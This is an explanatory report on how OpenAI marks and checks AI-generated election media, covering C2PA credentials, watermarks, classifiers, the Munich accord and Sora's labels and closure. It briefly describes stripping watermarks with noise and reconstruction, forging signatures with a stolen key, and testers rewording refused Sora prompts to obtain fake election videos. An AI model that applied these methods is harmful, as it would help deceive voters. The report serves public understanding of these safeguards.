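# How OpenAI's 2026 election plan marks AI-generated images, video and audio

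## How AI-generated media can be marked and checked

Generative AI tools turn a written request into a realistic picture, video or voice recording. Since these tools reached the general public in 2022, people who run or study elections have worried mainly about two uses. One is fabricating a statement or event with a realistic fake, called a deepfake, so that a candidate appears to say or do something they never said or did. The other is spreading false voting information, such as a wrong date or an invented rule, to keep people away from the polls. In early 2024, Brookings's *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* put both at the top of its list of dangers.

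Automated calls in New Hampshire had by then combined the two. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's Democratic presidential primary, a firm working for the political consultant Steve Kramer placed 9,581 calls to potential voters. A voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's told them, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, set out the details in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite Biden word. An acquaintance made the recording for $150 with software from the voice company ElevenLabs. Kramer also had the calls display the phone number of a prominent New Hampshire Democrat, who knew nothing about it until voters began calling back.

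The regulator fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, not for the fake voice. A state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, as Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). In a civil suit that the League of Women Voters helped bring, a federal court entered a default judgment against him and permanently barred him from sending deceptive AI-generated political robocalls.

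The FCC found three falsehoods in the calls: that Biden had recorded the message, that voting in the primary would use up a person's vote in November, and that the calls came from the number on the screen. Only the fake voice involved AI. The claim about voting would have been just as false if Kramer had hired an impressionist or read the script himself. Techniques for marking AI media are meant to show where a recording came from, so at best they would have exposed only the fake voice.

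### Four ways to identify AI media

Provenance is information about where a piece of media came from and how it was made or edited. Visible labels, signed metadata and invisible watermarks all convey provenance, but only if someone adds them. A classifier works without these marks, but it can only estimate whether media is AI-generated.

A visible label is a mark or notice that viewers can see, such as a logo in the corner of a picture or a line of text that a social network displays beside it. It works only if viewers notice it and believe it. Anyone with basic editing software can remove a label, and a forger can add one to a real photograph. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn of both risks in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study.

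Metadata is descriptive information that a file carries alongside the picture or sound. A company can sign it by adding a cryptographic signature, which makes any later change to the record or the media detectable. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, and records that follow it are called Content Credentials. The record has to reach the viewer inside the file, and the viewer needs software that can read it and that trusts the signer. The record is often lost because screenshots don't copy it and many platforms strip metadata from uploads, partly to protect their users' privacy, as NIST, the US standards agency, explained in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024).

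An invisible watermark is a signal in an image's pixels or in the sound itself, too faint for people to notice, that only matching software can detect. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, added one such watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID, to its images in 2026. Because the signal is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot that would remove metadata. A determined person can often remove the watermark, though. One method that NIST describes is to add enough random noise to overwhelm the signal, then remove the noise with software that reconstructs the picture. Researchers have proved mathematically that this works against any watermark that makes only small pixel-level changes to an existing image. Watermarks that shape the picture from the start of generation may be harder to remove. Making the detector public lets forgers keep altering a picture until the detector finds nothing,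 but hardly anyone can check for the watermark if the company keeps the detector private.

A classifier is a program that has learned, usually from large collections of real and AI-made files, to detect traces that generators leave, such as odd textures or regularities in the noise. It needs no cooperation from the maker, so it is the only option against someone who deliberately chose a tool that adds no marks. After the New Hampshire calls, an analysis by the voice-security firm Pindrop pointed to ElevenLabs' software. But a classifier needs training files that resemble the ones it will check, and generators keep changing. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested twelve detectors, counting retrained versions, on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Their accuracy ranged from 49 to 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. One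 of the better ones, FOX, had scored 99.8 percent on images from Stable Diffusion 1.3, a much older generator.

The likely reason is that newer generators leave fainter traces. That trend prompted *AIGI-26* (2026), a test collection of 126,600 images from 26 recent generators, twelve of them released in 2026. Detectors also do worse on pictures that have been altered in ordinary ways, as often happens when people share them online. In *Déjà VAE* (2026), resizing a picture once and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, lowered trained detectors' performance by 19 to 27 points.

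### Missed detections and false alarms

A check can miss a file made with the tool it is meant to detect (a missed detection) or wrongly flag a file that wasn't (a false alarm). For a general classifier, that tool can be any AI generator. Classifiers typically produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a file counts as AI-made. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but increases missed detections.

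*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured how often AI systems miss AI-generated images and how often they wrongly flag real photographs. It used 10,866 AI-generated images and an equal number of real photographs with misleading captions, all from posts on the social network X that users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes, a feature for attaching corrections. The study tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models that accept images. Google's Gemma 3 detected the most AI images, 70 percent, but also flagged 31 percent of the real photographs. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini flagged only 15 percent of the real photographs but missed 45 percent of the AI images.

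Suppose GPT-5-mini checks 1,000 images and 163 of them are AI-made, which is about the share that Chrysidis and colleagues found among misleading images on X. The model would correctly flag about 90. If it wrongly flagged the other 837 at the measured rate of 15 percent, it would flag about 126 of those too, so most of the images it flagged would not be AI-made.

Detection also got worse over time. RINE, one of the specialised detectors, caught 75 percent of the AI images from early 2023 and 39 percent of those from late 2025, while false alarms stayed roughly level across the six systems. Wrong labels may account for some of the apparent errors, but they can hardly explain miss rates of 30 to 59 percent. The researchers sorted the pictures with keywords and an AI model, and when they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91 percent of the AI-image labels.

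False alarms in politics help people disown real evidence. Before Argentina's 2023 presidential election, recordings spread in which Carlos Melconian, candidate Patricia Bullrich's pick for economy minister, seemed to offer government jobs in exchange for sexual favours. Bullrich dismissed the recordings as fabricated, possibly with AI. When Brookings described the case, nobody had established whether they were. Researchers call the benefit politicians get from such doubt the liar's dividend, and a detector that wrongly flags one real file in seven would regularly give them that benefit.

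A check for a signed record or a watermark should rarely produce false alarms unless someone forges the mark, because an ordinary photograph is unlikely to contain the right signal by accident. Its main weakness is missed detections, since it can't distinguish a file that has lost its mark from one that never had one. Fakes from another company's generator don't count as misses, because the check isn't designed to find them. A result of "no mark found" is therefore very weak evidence that a picture is real.

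### Origin and truth

Even an error-free check would show only where a file came from. Young and colleagues, whose employer helped found C2PA, write that validated provenance data "is not proof that the content is true".

The usual way to mislead with an image on X is to give a real photograph a false caption. Among the misleading images that Chrysidis and colleagues collected, 60 percent were real pictures in a false context, 23 percent were edited and 16 percent were AI-generated. Among the videos, 76 percent were real and 13 percent were AI-generated. The sample includes only posts that someone noticed and wrote a note about, so it may not match what circulates unnoticed, but marks on AI media probably leave most visual deception untouched. The marks could still matter more than those shares suggest, because AI-generated images were about one and a half times as common among the most viral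 image posts as among image posts in general.

AI-generated media is not necessarily deceptive. A generated drawing of a queue outside a polling station deceives nobody if it looks like a drawing, and NIST cautions against labels that treat "synthetic" as meaning "harmful".

Young and colleagues describe an attack that makes genuine news photographs look fake. The attacker changes a trivial detail with an AI editing tool, which accurately marks the result as modified with AI. A checker that reports only "AI" then misleads people about a real picture. The researchers propose showing people the original and the region that changed, so that they can judge whether the edit matters.

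### From the tool to the voter

A mark helps a voter only if the tool adds it, it survives sharing, someone looks for it, and the viewer understands the result. Different people control each of these steps. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about 40% of the time.

The maker of a tool controls whether its output is marked only as long as the tool runs on the maker's own computers. Someone who has a generator's source code can usually switch off the watermarking without retraining the model. Once a file is marked, whether the mark survives depends largely on what social networks and messaging apps do to uploaded files.

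Looking for a mark takes time, effort and often some luck. Many watermarks have their own detector, so a person with a suspicious picture may have to guess which company's tool made it, or try several detectors. There isn't always enough time for this before an election. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio clip spread in which a party leader seemed to discuss buying votes. Fact-checkers quickly cast doubt on it, but the country was in its 48-hour pre-election silence, when media outlets and politicians must refrain from election announcements, and the correction did not spread well.

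How people interpret the results of provenance checks is perhaps the least settled part. NIST cites an experiment in which people saw notices that a provenance record was incomplete or falsified. They trusted the media less than when they saw no provenance information, even when the media was not deceptive. They seem to have taken a problem with the record as a problem with the media itself.

Most of these methods would have failed against the New Hampshire call, because a person who answers the phone has no file to inspect and no reason to look for a watermark. The voice also came from another company's software, so it would not have carried an OpenAI mark.

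OpenAI published its election plan, *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, on 27 May 2026. Brazil's general election was due in October, and the US midterms, which decide control of Congress, were due on 3 November. People could make images with OpenAI's models in ChatGPT, in the coding product Codex, and through the interface that lets other companies build on those models. OpenAI had closed its video product, Sora, a month before publishing the plan, and its audio tools had no watermark until 31 July, so the plan's own provenance measures covered only images.

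## The 2024 election plan and signed metadata on images

OpenAI (2024) published its first election plan, *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections*, on 15 January 2024, six days before the New Hampshire calls. Most of the plan dealt with misuse and voting information rather than marking media. OpenAI barred people from using its models to build applications for political campaigning, chatbots that posed as candidates, or anything that discouraged voting. DALL·E, the image generator in ChatGPT, had guardrails to decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. When Americans asked where to vote, ChatGPT would direct them to CanIVote.org under an arrangement with the National Association of Secretaries of State.

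In its 2024 election plan, OpenAI listed signed C2PA metadata on images from DALL·E 3, then its latest image generator, as a transparency measure. It also said it was experimenting with a classifier to recognise DALL·E images and would soon let journalists, platforms and researchers test it. The metadata seems to have arrived slightly after the plan, although the plan's web page now describes it as already in place. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Announces Watermark For Authenticating DALL-E 3 Images* reproduces a company post of 6 February announcing that images from ChatGPT and the API, OpenAI's interface for other companies' software, "now include" the metadata.

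On 8 November 2024, three days after the US presidential election, OpenAI added the plan's results to the page. In the month before the vote, ChatGPT had directed people to CanIVote.org in about 1 million replies. On election day and the day after, it referred people who asked for election results to news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters in about 2 million replies. OpenAI also estimated that in the month before the vote ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz. The company said it had seen no evidence of election-related influence operations using its models to go viral or build lasting audiences in the US.

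The refusals average more than 8,000 a day, but that figure counts requests, not attempted deepfakes. One user could account for dozens, and a harmless request, such as a birthday card with Biden on it, would also have counted. OpenAI did not say how many requests for pictures of the five politicians got through, so the success rate is unknown. It gave no results for provenance, such as the number of images that went out with signed metadata or an estimate of how many still had it when voters saw them.

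Metadata is useful only for images that the tool makes, since a refused request leaves no image to mark. Those images can still be misleading about an election even if they don't show a politician.

### How Content Credentials work

A manifest, the signed record that holds a file's Content Credentials, contains assertions, a claim and a digital signature. Assertions are statements about the file. The claim lists the assertions, and the signature covers the claim. C2PA (2025) explained in a guide to common questions that the standard defines 20 kinds of assertion and requires two of them. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other ties the manifest to the file with a hash.

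A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file's bytes. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing even one pixel gives a completely different one. The manifest usually sits inside the file whose hash it contains, so adding the hash would change the file's hash. To avoid this, the signing software reserves a blank space for the manifest, hashes everything outside that space, and then fills in the result.

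The claim contains a hash of each assertion, and the software signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. If a forger repaints part of the picture, the picture's hash no longer matches the one in the assertion. If the forger corrects the assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If the forger corrects the claim as well, the signature fails, and making a new one requires the private key.

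A program that reads manifests checks the signature with the matching public key, which comes with the manifest in a certificate. The certificate is a digital document in which a certification authority vouches for who owns the key. Web browsers use the same technology to check that they have reached a bank's real website. The program then tries to trace the certificate back to an authority on the C2PA Trust List, C2PA's own list of approved authorities.

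The C2PA specification grades manifests at three levels. A "well-formed" manifest follows the rules of the format. It is also "valid" if nobody has changed it since signing, the signature checks out, and the certificate had neither expired nor been revoked. It is "trusted" only if the certificate also leads back to an authority that the reader accepts. Without this last requirement, forgery would be easy, because anyone can generate a key, set up their own certification authority and sign a manifest that names OpenAI's software as the maker. Such a manifest could pass as valid and fool a journalist who didn't check whether it was also trusted.

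A manifest without a time-stamp stops being valid when its certificate expires. To prevent this, the signer can ask an independent time-stamping authority to confirm that the signature existed on a certain date. The manifest can then stay valid indefinitely, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, an earlier version of the specification.

When someone edits a picture in software that supports the standard, the software writes a new manifest with a hash of the changed picture. It lists the earlier version as an "ingredient", normally with its old manifest attached. Later editors may remove some assertions, such as camera details, but they must record the removal, and they may not remove the list of actions or the hash. In an example from an August 2024 update to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), a user had asked ChatGPT to put a Santa hat on a DALL·E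 picture of a caterpillar, and the credential showed the tool, the edit and a conversion to another file format.

These measures protect the record after it is signed, but they don't ensure that the original statements are true. This is a smaller problem for OpenAI's images than for a photographer's caption, because the company that runs DALL·E is the one stating that DALL·E made the picture.

### A generated polling station and its screenshot

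Suppose that in October 2024 someone asks ChatGPT for a photorealistic picture of an enormous queue outside a polling station, and DALL·E 3 makes one. OpenAI's software hashes the file, adds a "created" action that names DALL·E, and signs the claim. A reporter who receives that exact file can open it in a C2PA reader and see which tool made it and when, but not who asked for it. According to OpenAI's November 2026 help page, its provenance signals include no details about the user or the prompt.

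The user now crops out a badly drawn hand. In an editor that supports C2PA, the crop adds a second manifest and the history stays intact. An editor without that support may copy the old manifest into the new file, in which case software that reads the manifest will report that the hash and the picture don't match. The editor may also drop the manifest, in which case the software will find no manifest to check.

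Finally, the user opens the picture on a phone and takes a screenshot. The phone saves the colours on its display to a new file, without copying the manifest from the original. The screenshot shows the same queue outside the polling station, but a C2PA reader finds no Content Credentials in it, just as it would find none in a real photograph from a camera that doesn't write them.

People also lose the record by accident. Social networks often make smaller or more compressed copies of uploads. A copy may look identical, but C2PA points out that its bytes are different, so the old hash cannot match. The platform would have to sign a new manifest for its copy to continue the chain.

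C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository. An invisible watermark carrying an identifier can link the picture to that copy. So can a fingerprint, a summary of the picture's appearance that stays much the same when somebody resizes it. Fingerprints find near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result. OpenAI's images had no such backup until SynthID arrived in May 2026.

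Wider use of credentials could also cast doubt on real photographs. The World Privacy Forum warned in a critical report on C2PA that missing metadata can itself count against a file. If voters came to expect metadata, a real photograph of a long queue that had lost it in a messaging app would look as suspicious as a screenshot of a fake one.

### What conformance adds

For years C2PA used an interim list of certificates to decide which signers its Verify website showed as trusted. It opened a formal conformance programme in 2025 and froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Certificates already on the list work until they expire, and C2PA treats files signed with them as valid under the older, less strict rules.

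OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (19 May 2026) that it had become a "C2PA Conforming Generator Product". To get this status, a company signs a legal agreement with C2PA and submits evidence that its product follows the specification and meets security requirements, including how the company protects the signing key and the computers that create the credentials. C2PA then adds the product to a public list, and the company can obtain a certificate from an authority on the official trust list. The certificate states an assurance level, which reflects how much scrutiny the product passed, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. OpenAI did not give its level in the announcement.

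The security requirements matter because a signature proves only that somebody used the private key. Someone who stole OpenAI's key, or tricked the company's systems into signing a file from elsewhere, could pass off any picture as OpenAI's. Software that checks signatures would mark the forgery as trusted until somebody noticed and revoked the certificate. Conformance gives outsiders some reason to think that OpenAI guards against this, and it lets other companies' software recognise the signature without a separate arrangement.

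OpenAI wrote that provenance works only if it survives beyond the first platform, and that "conformance makes that possible". This is right in a weak sense, since a social network that wants to preserve the record now has a standard way to recognise it. But OpenAI's conforming status puts obligations only on OpenAI. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* sets out a separate category for products that read credentials. A network that never applied can strip a conforming manifest as easily as any other, and the screenshot of the polling station would still carry no credentials.

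### The 2024 image classifier

OpenAI knew about the screenshot problem from the start. In a case study for the Partnership on AI, which had drawn up voluntary practices for synthetic media, OpenAI (2024) described metadata approaches as "easily evaded, even by unsophisticated actors". It also thought a motivated opponent could get around watermarks fairly easily. So when it began to work on image provenance in 2023, it put a classifier first, because a classifier may still work on a screenshot.

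OpenAI planned to give its image classifier only to selected testers because of its experience with an earlier tool. In January 2023 it had released a classifier for AI-written text, with the limitations clearly stated. It withdrew that classifier in July because of its low accuracy and concern that people were relying on it for consequential decisions. OpenAI concluded that users may not take stated limitations into account.

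In early internal tests, the classifier was more than 99 percent accurate at telling whether an unmodified image came from DALL·E. Accuracy stayed above 95 percent after cropping, resizing or JPEG compression, and after testers pasted text or cutouts from real photographs over small parts of the image.

OpenAI opened applications on 7 May 2024 through its Researcher Access Program. It invited research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits, and did not mention the platforms it had listed in January. The published rates, again from its own tests of an early version, were:

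| Images tested | Share that the classifier attributed to DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|
| Made with DALL·E 3 | about 98% |
| Made with other companies' AI models | about 5–10% |
| Not made with AI | less than about 0.5% |

The 5 to 10 percent error rate in the middle row makes the classifier unreliable for identifying DALL·E 3 images, the
task it was built for. If 10,000 pictures from a social network included 100 from DALL·E 3, 1,900 from other generators and 8,000 from cameras, the classifier would correctly flag about 98 of the DALL·E 3 images. It would also flag between 95 and 190 images from other generators and up to 40 real photographs. A flag would be useful evidence that a picture was AI-made, since more than four in five flagged pictures would be, but only about 30 to 50 percent would come from DALL·E 3. A trusted signature from OpenAI avoids this confusion with other companies' images.

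OpenAI no longer uses the classifier and has moved on to newer image models. In May 2026 the company launched the public checking tool, which looks for OpenAI's Content Credentials and SynthID watermark in an uploaded file. OpenAI says the tool builds on what it learned from the classifier. Anyone can use the tool, whereas only the company and its chosen testers could run the classifier, a drawback OpenAI had acknowledged in the case study because the public learned nothing from it. However, the tool can't find anything in an image that has lost both marks, while a classifier could still make an estimate.

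For audio, OpenAI used a watermark from the start. In the May 2024 announcement, it said it had built one into Voice Engine, its voice-cloning tool, but it published no detection rates. Few people could have made a fake with Voice Engine, because it was in a limited research preview.

### The Munich accord

No single company's marks could cover fakes made with other companies' tools. On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and ElevenLabs. Midjourney, a popular image generator, did not sign that day. The number of signatories later rose to 27.

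The accord covered two kinds of convincing AI-made audio, video and images. The first deceptively fakes or alters the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials or other "key stakeholders" in an election. The second gives voters false information about when, where or how they can vote. The fake Biden call would easily have qualified. The picture of the polling station might not qualify unless the people in the queue count as key stakeholders, even though it could well persuade somebody to stay at home.

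The signatories made eight commitments for the rest of 2024. They promised to work "toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic AI-generated media, and named C2PA and SynthID as examples of suitable methods. They also promised to try to detect deceptive content on their platforms, to share methods with each other and to tell the public what they were doing. The accord did not cover research models or products aimed mainly at businesses. OpenAI had announced metadata on its images ten days earlier, so the clause on marking did not require it to do anything new for images.

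O'Brien and Swenson (2024) called the accord "largely symbolic" in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, an Associated Press report. The companies had not committed to banning or removing deepfakes, and the reporters thought the accord's vagueness had probably helped to attract such a varied group. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, more or less agreed that the accord was loose, but defended this because each company had its own content policies and the accord was not meant as a "straitjacket". His defence has some merit, since Congress had passed no law on AI in politics and a stricter text might have kept out X, a surprise signatory.

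The advocacy group Free Press criticized the accord that same day in a press release, *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), calling it "more empty promises". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, welcomed the pledges but called them "entirely unenforceable". Three months later, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had still not seen enough concrete action.

A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) tried to establish what the companies had done from their answers to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, their progress updates on the accord's website and their replies to the center's own questions. About 85 percent of the 27 signatories answered Warner, fewer than half posted an update, and 12 replied to the center. On average, the companies' reports addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments. OpenAI was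 one of six companies that responded through all three channels, and it reported progress on several commitments.

Those results measure how well companies reported, not how well they performed. The Brennan Center accepted each company's account without checking it, and had little choice, because the accord included no agreed measures of progress and no independent audit. As the accord's one-year term ended, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* made a similar complaint about missing benchmarks. It urged AI companies to follow a social media standard by publishing enforcement numbers and the accuracy of their automated systems. OpenAI's error rates for its classifier were roughly this kind of disclosure, although OpenAI had measured them itself.

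Even good reporting would not have shown how much the safeguards mattered. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes an attempt to collect every use of AI in political communications around the 2024 US election. The researchers asked political consultants and the public for examples, and their assistants searched Meta's and Google's political ad archives by hand for a small grey line of text that disclosed digital creation. They found 71 cases, many of them satire or open propaganda, and attributed the low total partly to platforms sharing too little data. This record is too incomplete to show how many deceptive pictures OpenAI's refusals prevented, or whether its metadata ever exposed one.

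## Labels on Sora video and the closure of Sora, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's 2024 election plan covered marks on still images only. The company previewed a video generator, Sora, in February 2024 but released it to the public on 9 December, five weeks after the US presidential election. Sora could make clips of up to 20 seconds from a written request, animate a picture or extend an existing video. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), only adults who paid for ChatGPT could use it at first. It was also unavailable at launch in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

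### Optional labels on the first Sora

The *Sora System Card* (2024), OpenAI's description of the model's risks and safeguards, lists three ways to trace a video to Sora. Every file would carry Content Credentials, the signed metadata already on DALL·E images. A moving Sora watermark would appear on the video by default. OpenAI's investigators would also have a private search tool to check whether a clip came from Sora.

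Sora videos had a visible watermark by default, but OpenAI let paying users download videos without it because artists who tried Sora before its release had found that it got in the way of their work. This was a large exception, since everyone who used Sora at launch was a paying user of some kind. The files without the watermark still had Content Credentials, but these are metadata, which OpenAI had described as easy to evade.

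OpenAI says its search tool uses "technical attributes" of the videos Sora has generated, presumably by comparing a suspicious clip with a stored record of them. The tool adds nothing to the file and could therefore recognise a clip that had lost both marks. But only OpenAI could run it, so a journalist who doubted a video would have had to ask the company.

OpenAI also built a filter to block deceptive election videos, such as a scene of fraud at a polling station. On about 500 artificial test prompts, the filter caught 98 percent of the deceptive ones, and 89 percent of the prompts it flagged were deceptive. The 89 percent figure would probably be lower in everyday use, where deceptive requests are likely to be rarer. OpenAI also conceded that a filter can't judge everything from the request, because a protest scene that can be legitimate art becomes disinformation when somebody posts it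 as news.

### Different rules in the app and the API

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. It added speech and sound synchronised with the picture, so a fake newsreader could read out a false story. OpenAI offered it free through sora.com and a new iPhone app with a social feed. Access was by invitation and at first limited to the US and Canada, according to the company's announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Developers soon got access through the API.

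In the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI promised three measures for its "first-party" products, meaning the ones it ran itself: Content Credentials on all files, a visible moving watermark on videos downloaded from the website or the app, and internal tools for detecting its own video and audio. In a companion post, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI wrote more broadly that all outputs had a visible watermark at launch and that all Sora videos had Content Credentials.

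The rules on showing real people depended on consent. A user could make a short recording that verified their identity and captured their face and voice. They could then choose who could put them in videos, and could withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI called this feature cameos, and later characters. OpenAI also tried to block videos of public figures who had not opted in, and restricted uploads of photos of real people.

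Dead people can't opt in, and users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his daughter Bernice King called demeaning. Digital Watch's *MLK estate pushback prompts new Sora 2 guardrails at OpenAI* reports that OpenAI paused depictions of King. OpenAI argued that showing historical figures served "strong free speech interests", but it let their estates request removal. By 20 October it had also tightened controls on copying living people's faces and voices, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) later noted that the company acted on public figures only after an outcry from families and an actors' union.

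By March 2026, OpenAI had relaxed one of the rules. Users could upload photos of family and friends and turn them into videos if they attested that the people in the photos had agreed. In *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), OpenAI said that these videos would always have a watermark when shared. The watermark was a more important safeguard for these videos because an attestation is only the user's word.

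The API had stricter rules about depicting people. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*, it would not generate any real people and rejected input images with human faces. But its labeling was looser. OpenAI had promised the visible watermark only for downloads from its own website and app, and Roboin Blog's *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos* (2025) reported that API videos had no visible mark.

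| | App and website | API |
|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | On all videos at launch, on "many" by March 2026 | None promised, and none present according to Roboin Blog |
| Content Credentials | Promised on every video | Included in OpenAI's general statement about Sora videos, but not in the system card's promise |
| Living public figures | Blocked unless they had opted in | Blocked |
| Photos of other people | Restricted at launch, allowed with attested consent by March 2026 | Images with human faces rejected |

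An app developer could therefore have offered the public Sora videos with no visible label. The ban on real people would have made it hard to produce a deepfake of a candidate this way, but it would not have stopped someone from making an invented scene with invented people, such as a poll worker tearing up ballots.

### How the labels worked in practice

The universal visible watermark lasted less than two weeks. Roboin Blog reported that around 11 October 2025, OpenAI stopped adding it to videos that subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, the $200-a-month plan, made from text alone. The change also applied to videos they had made earlier. Videos based on an uploaded image kept the mark, as did those from the cheaper Plus plan. OpenAI had not announced the change when the blog reported it.

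The signed metadata may also have been less complete than OpenAI said. In *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a user of the web forum LessWrong reports checking downloads from the Sora website with two standard C2PA readers. The user found no Content Credentials in videos with the visible watermark, only in the unmarked videos that Pro subscribers could download. This was one person's test on one computer, and it didn't cover the iPhone app or later months. If the pattern was general, though, most files had only one of the two marks, so there was no backup if that mark was removed.

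People were removing the visible mark from Sora videos within weeks of the launch. Other tools added a Sora mark to ordinary videos, as Roboin Blog pointed out. A viewer who relied on the mark could therefore miss a Sora video or mistake an ordinary video for one.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, found three Sora videos with intact watermarks that went viral in early October 2025 as supposed evidence that police had detained and pepper-sprayed Antifa protesters. They drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many users seemed to believe them despite the watermarks. Nobody measured what share of viewers noticed the watermarks or knew what they meant, but these cases are a more direct test of a visible label than anything OpenAI published about it.

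### NewsGuard's tests of Sora 2

NewsGuard also tested how readily Sora 2 would illustrate false news. For *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025), two analysts took 20 false claims that had spread online between 24 September and 10 October. They left out six claims about named public officials because OpenAI already prohibited depicting public figures. They typed each claim into Sora as a plain statement and, if Sora blocked it, tried up to two other wordings.

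Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 false claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with a presenter stating the claim. Others showed the claimed event. One of these, of US immigration officers detaining a toddler, looked more convincing than the blurry picture that had originally accompanied the claim. Sora blocked the other four claims, including two about vaccines or medicines, but the analysts could not work out how these differed from the rest.

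Three of the successful videos were about elections. During Moldova's vote in September 2025, Russian media falsely reported that officials ripped up ballots, that people voted twice and that someone stuffed ballot boxes. Sora made a video for each claim in under five minutes. It also made videos for two other claims in the sample that came from Russian influence operations.

Twenty claims is a small sample, and the 80 percent rate applies to people who keep trying after a refusal, compared with 55 percent on the first try. Either rate is high enough to show that an ordinary user could get this sort of video without technical skill. The test didn't measure how often people did so, or whether a fake broadcast persuades more people than a written lie.

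Sora's rule on public figures worked better. When the analysts used the name of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, Sora blocked the request. On 10 October an indirect description produced a man who resembled him, but the same wording failed on several accounts five and six days later. Similar attempts with Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed. The rule did not cover scenes without public figures, and a video claiming election fraud often needs to show only an anonymous official and a ballot box.

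OpenAI's tests don't measure that gap. The Sora 2 system card reports that safeguards blocked 95.5 percent of videos with forbidden political persuasion and let through 98.7 percent of harmless ones, but a fabricated news report about torn ballots may not count as persuasion. The 2024 card gave a separate result for deceptive election content, the category that best fits the Moldovan videos, but the Sora 2 card does not. OpenAI may have kept the old filter without reporting on it, in which case the filter did not stop three fairly crude requests.

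OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told NewsGuard that the company's policies prohibited misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and that it acted when it detected misuse. Felix also pointed to the watermark, the Content Credentials and the internal search tools, which OpenAI says can trace videos to Sora "with high accuracy". The company has published no error rates for these tools. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) cites misinformation researchers who had generated videos of mass shootings and bomb scares and told the Guardian that the protections were effectively "not real".

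By January 2026 NewsGuard had tested whether three chatbots could identify Sora videos as AI-generated. Its analysts made 20 Sora videos of false claims and showed them to the chatbots without the visible watermark. OpenAI's ChatGPT failed to identify them as AI-generated 92.5 percent of the time, xAI's Grok 95 percent and Google's Gemini 78 percent, The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. Some answers confirmed false events as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026).

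NewsGuard could not use OpenAI's internal search tools, so these results don't measure how well those tools work, but they do show that the tools did little to help the public. OpenAI could perhaps trace a Sora video internally, but its chatbot, which far more people could use, almost always failed to recognize one. The company had no public checking tool until May 2026, after the Sora app had closed.

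### The closure in two stages

On 24 March 2026, one day after publishing the post on creating with Sora safely, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Developers kept access until 24 September, a date also given on OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. OpenAI later confirmed in its developer guide that the Sora 2 models and the video API had shut down that day, with no one-to-one replacement.

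OpenAI gave focus and computing power as its reasons for closing Sora. Its spokesperson Kayla Wood told The Verge that demand for computing was growing and that the Sora team would continue research on simulating the world to advance robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that Sora used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora lost roughly $1 million a day, and that its daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell by more than half.

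Sam Gregory, the executive director of Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI, was angry that none of these reasons concerned deepfakes. In *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026), he complained that companies seemed to change course for business reasons and not because of real harm. He argued that six months of Sora had made it normal for people to be unsure about what they saw, both in casual comedy and in war footage from Iran. He said the consequences would continue even if the app was gone.

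Gregory is right that closing a generator does nothing about the videos people have already saved and shared. His larger claim, that Sora changed how people look at video in general, is harder to test, because Google, xAI and others were releasing realistic video generators in the same period. Those generators also limit what closing Sora could achieve, because anyone who wanted a fake video for the midterms could use one of them.

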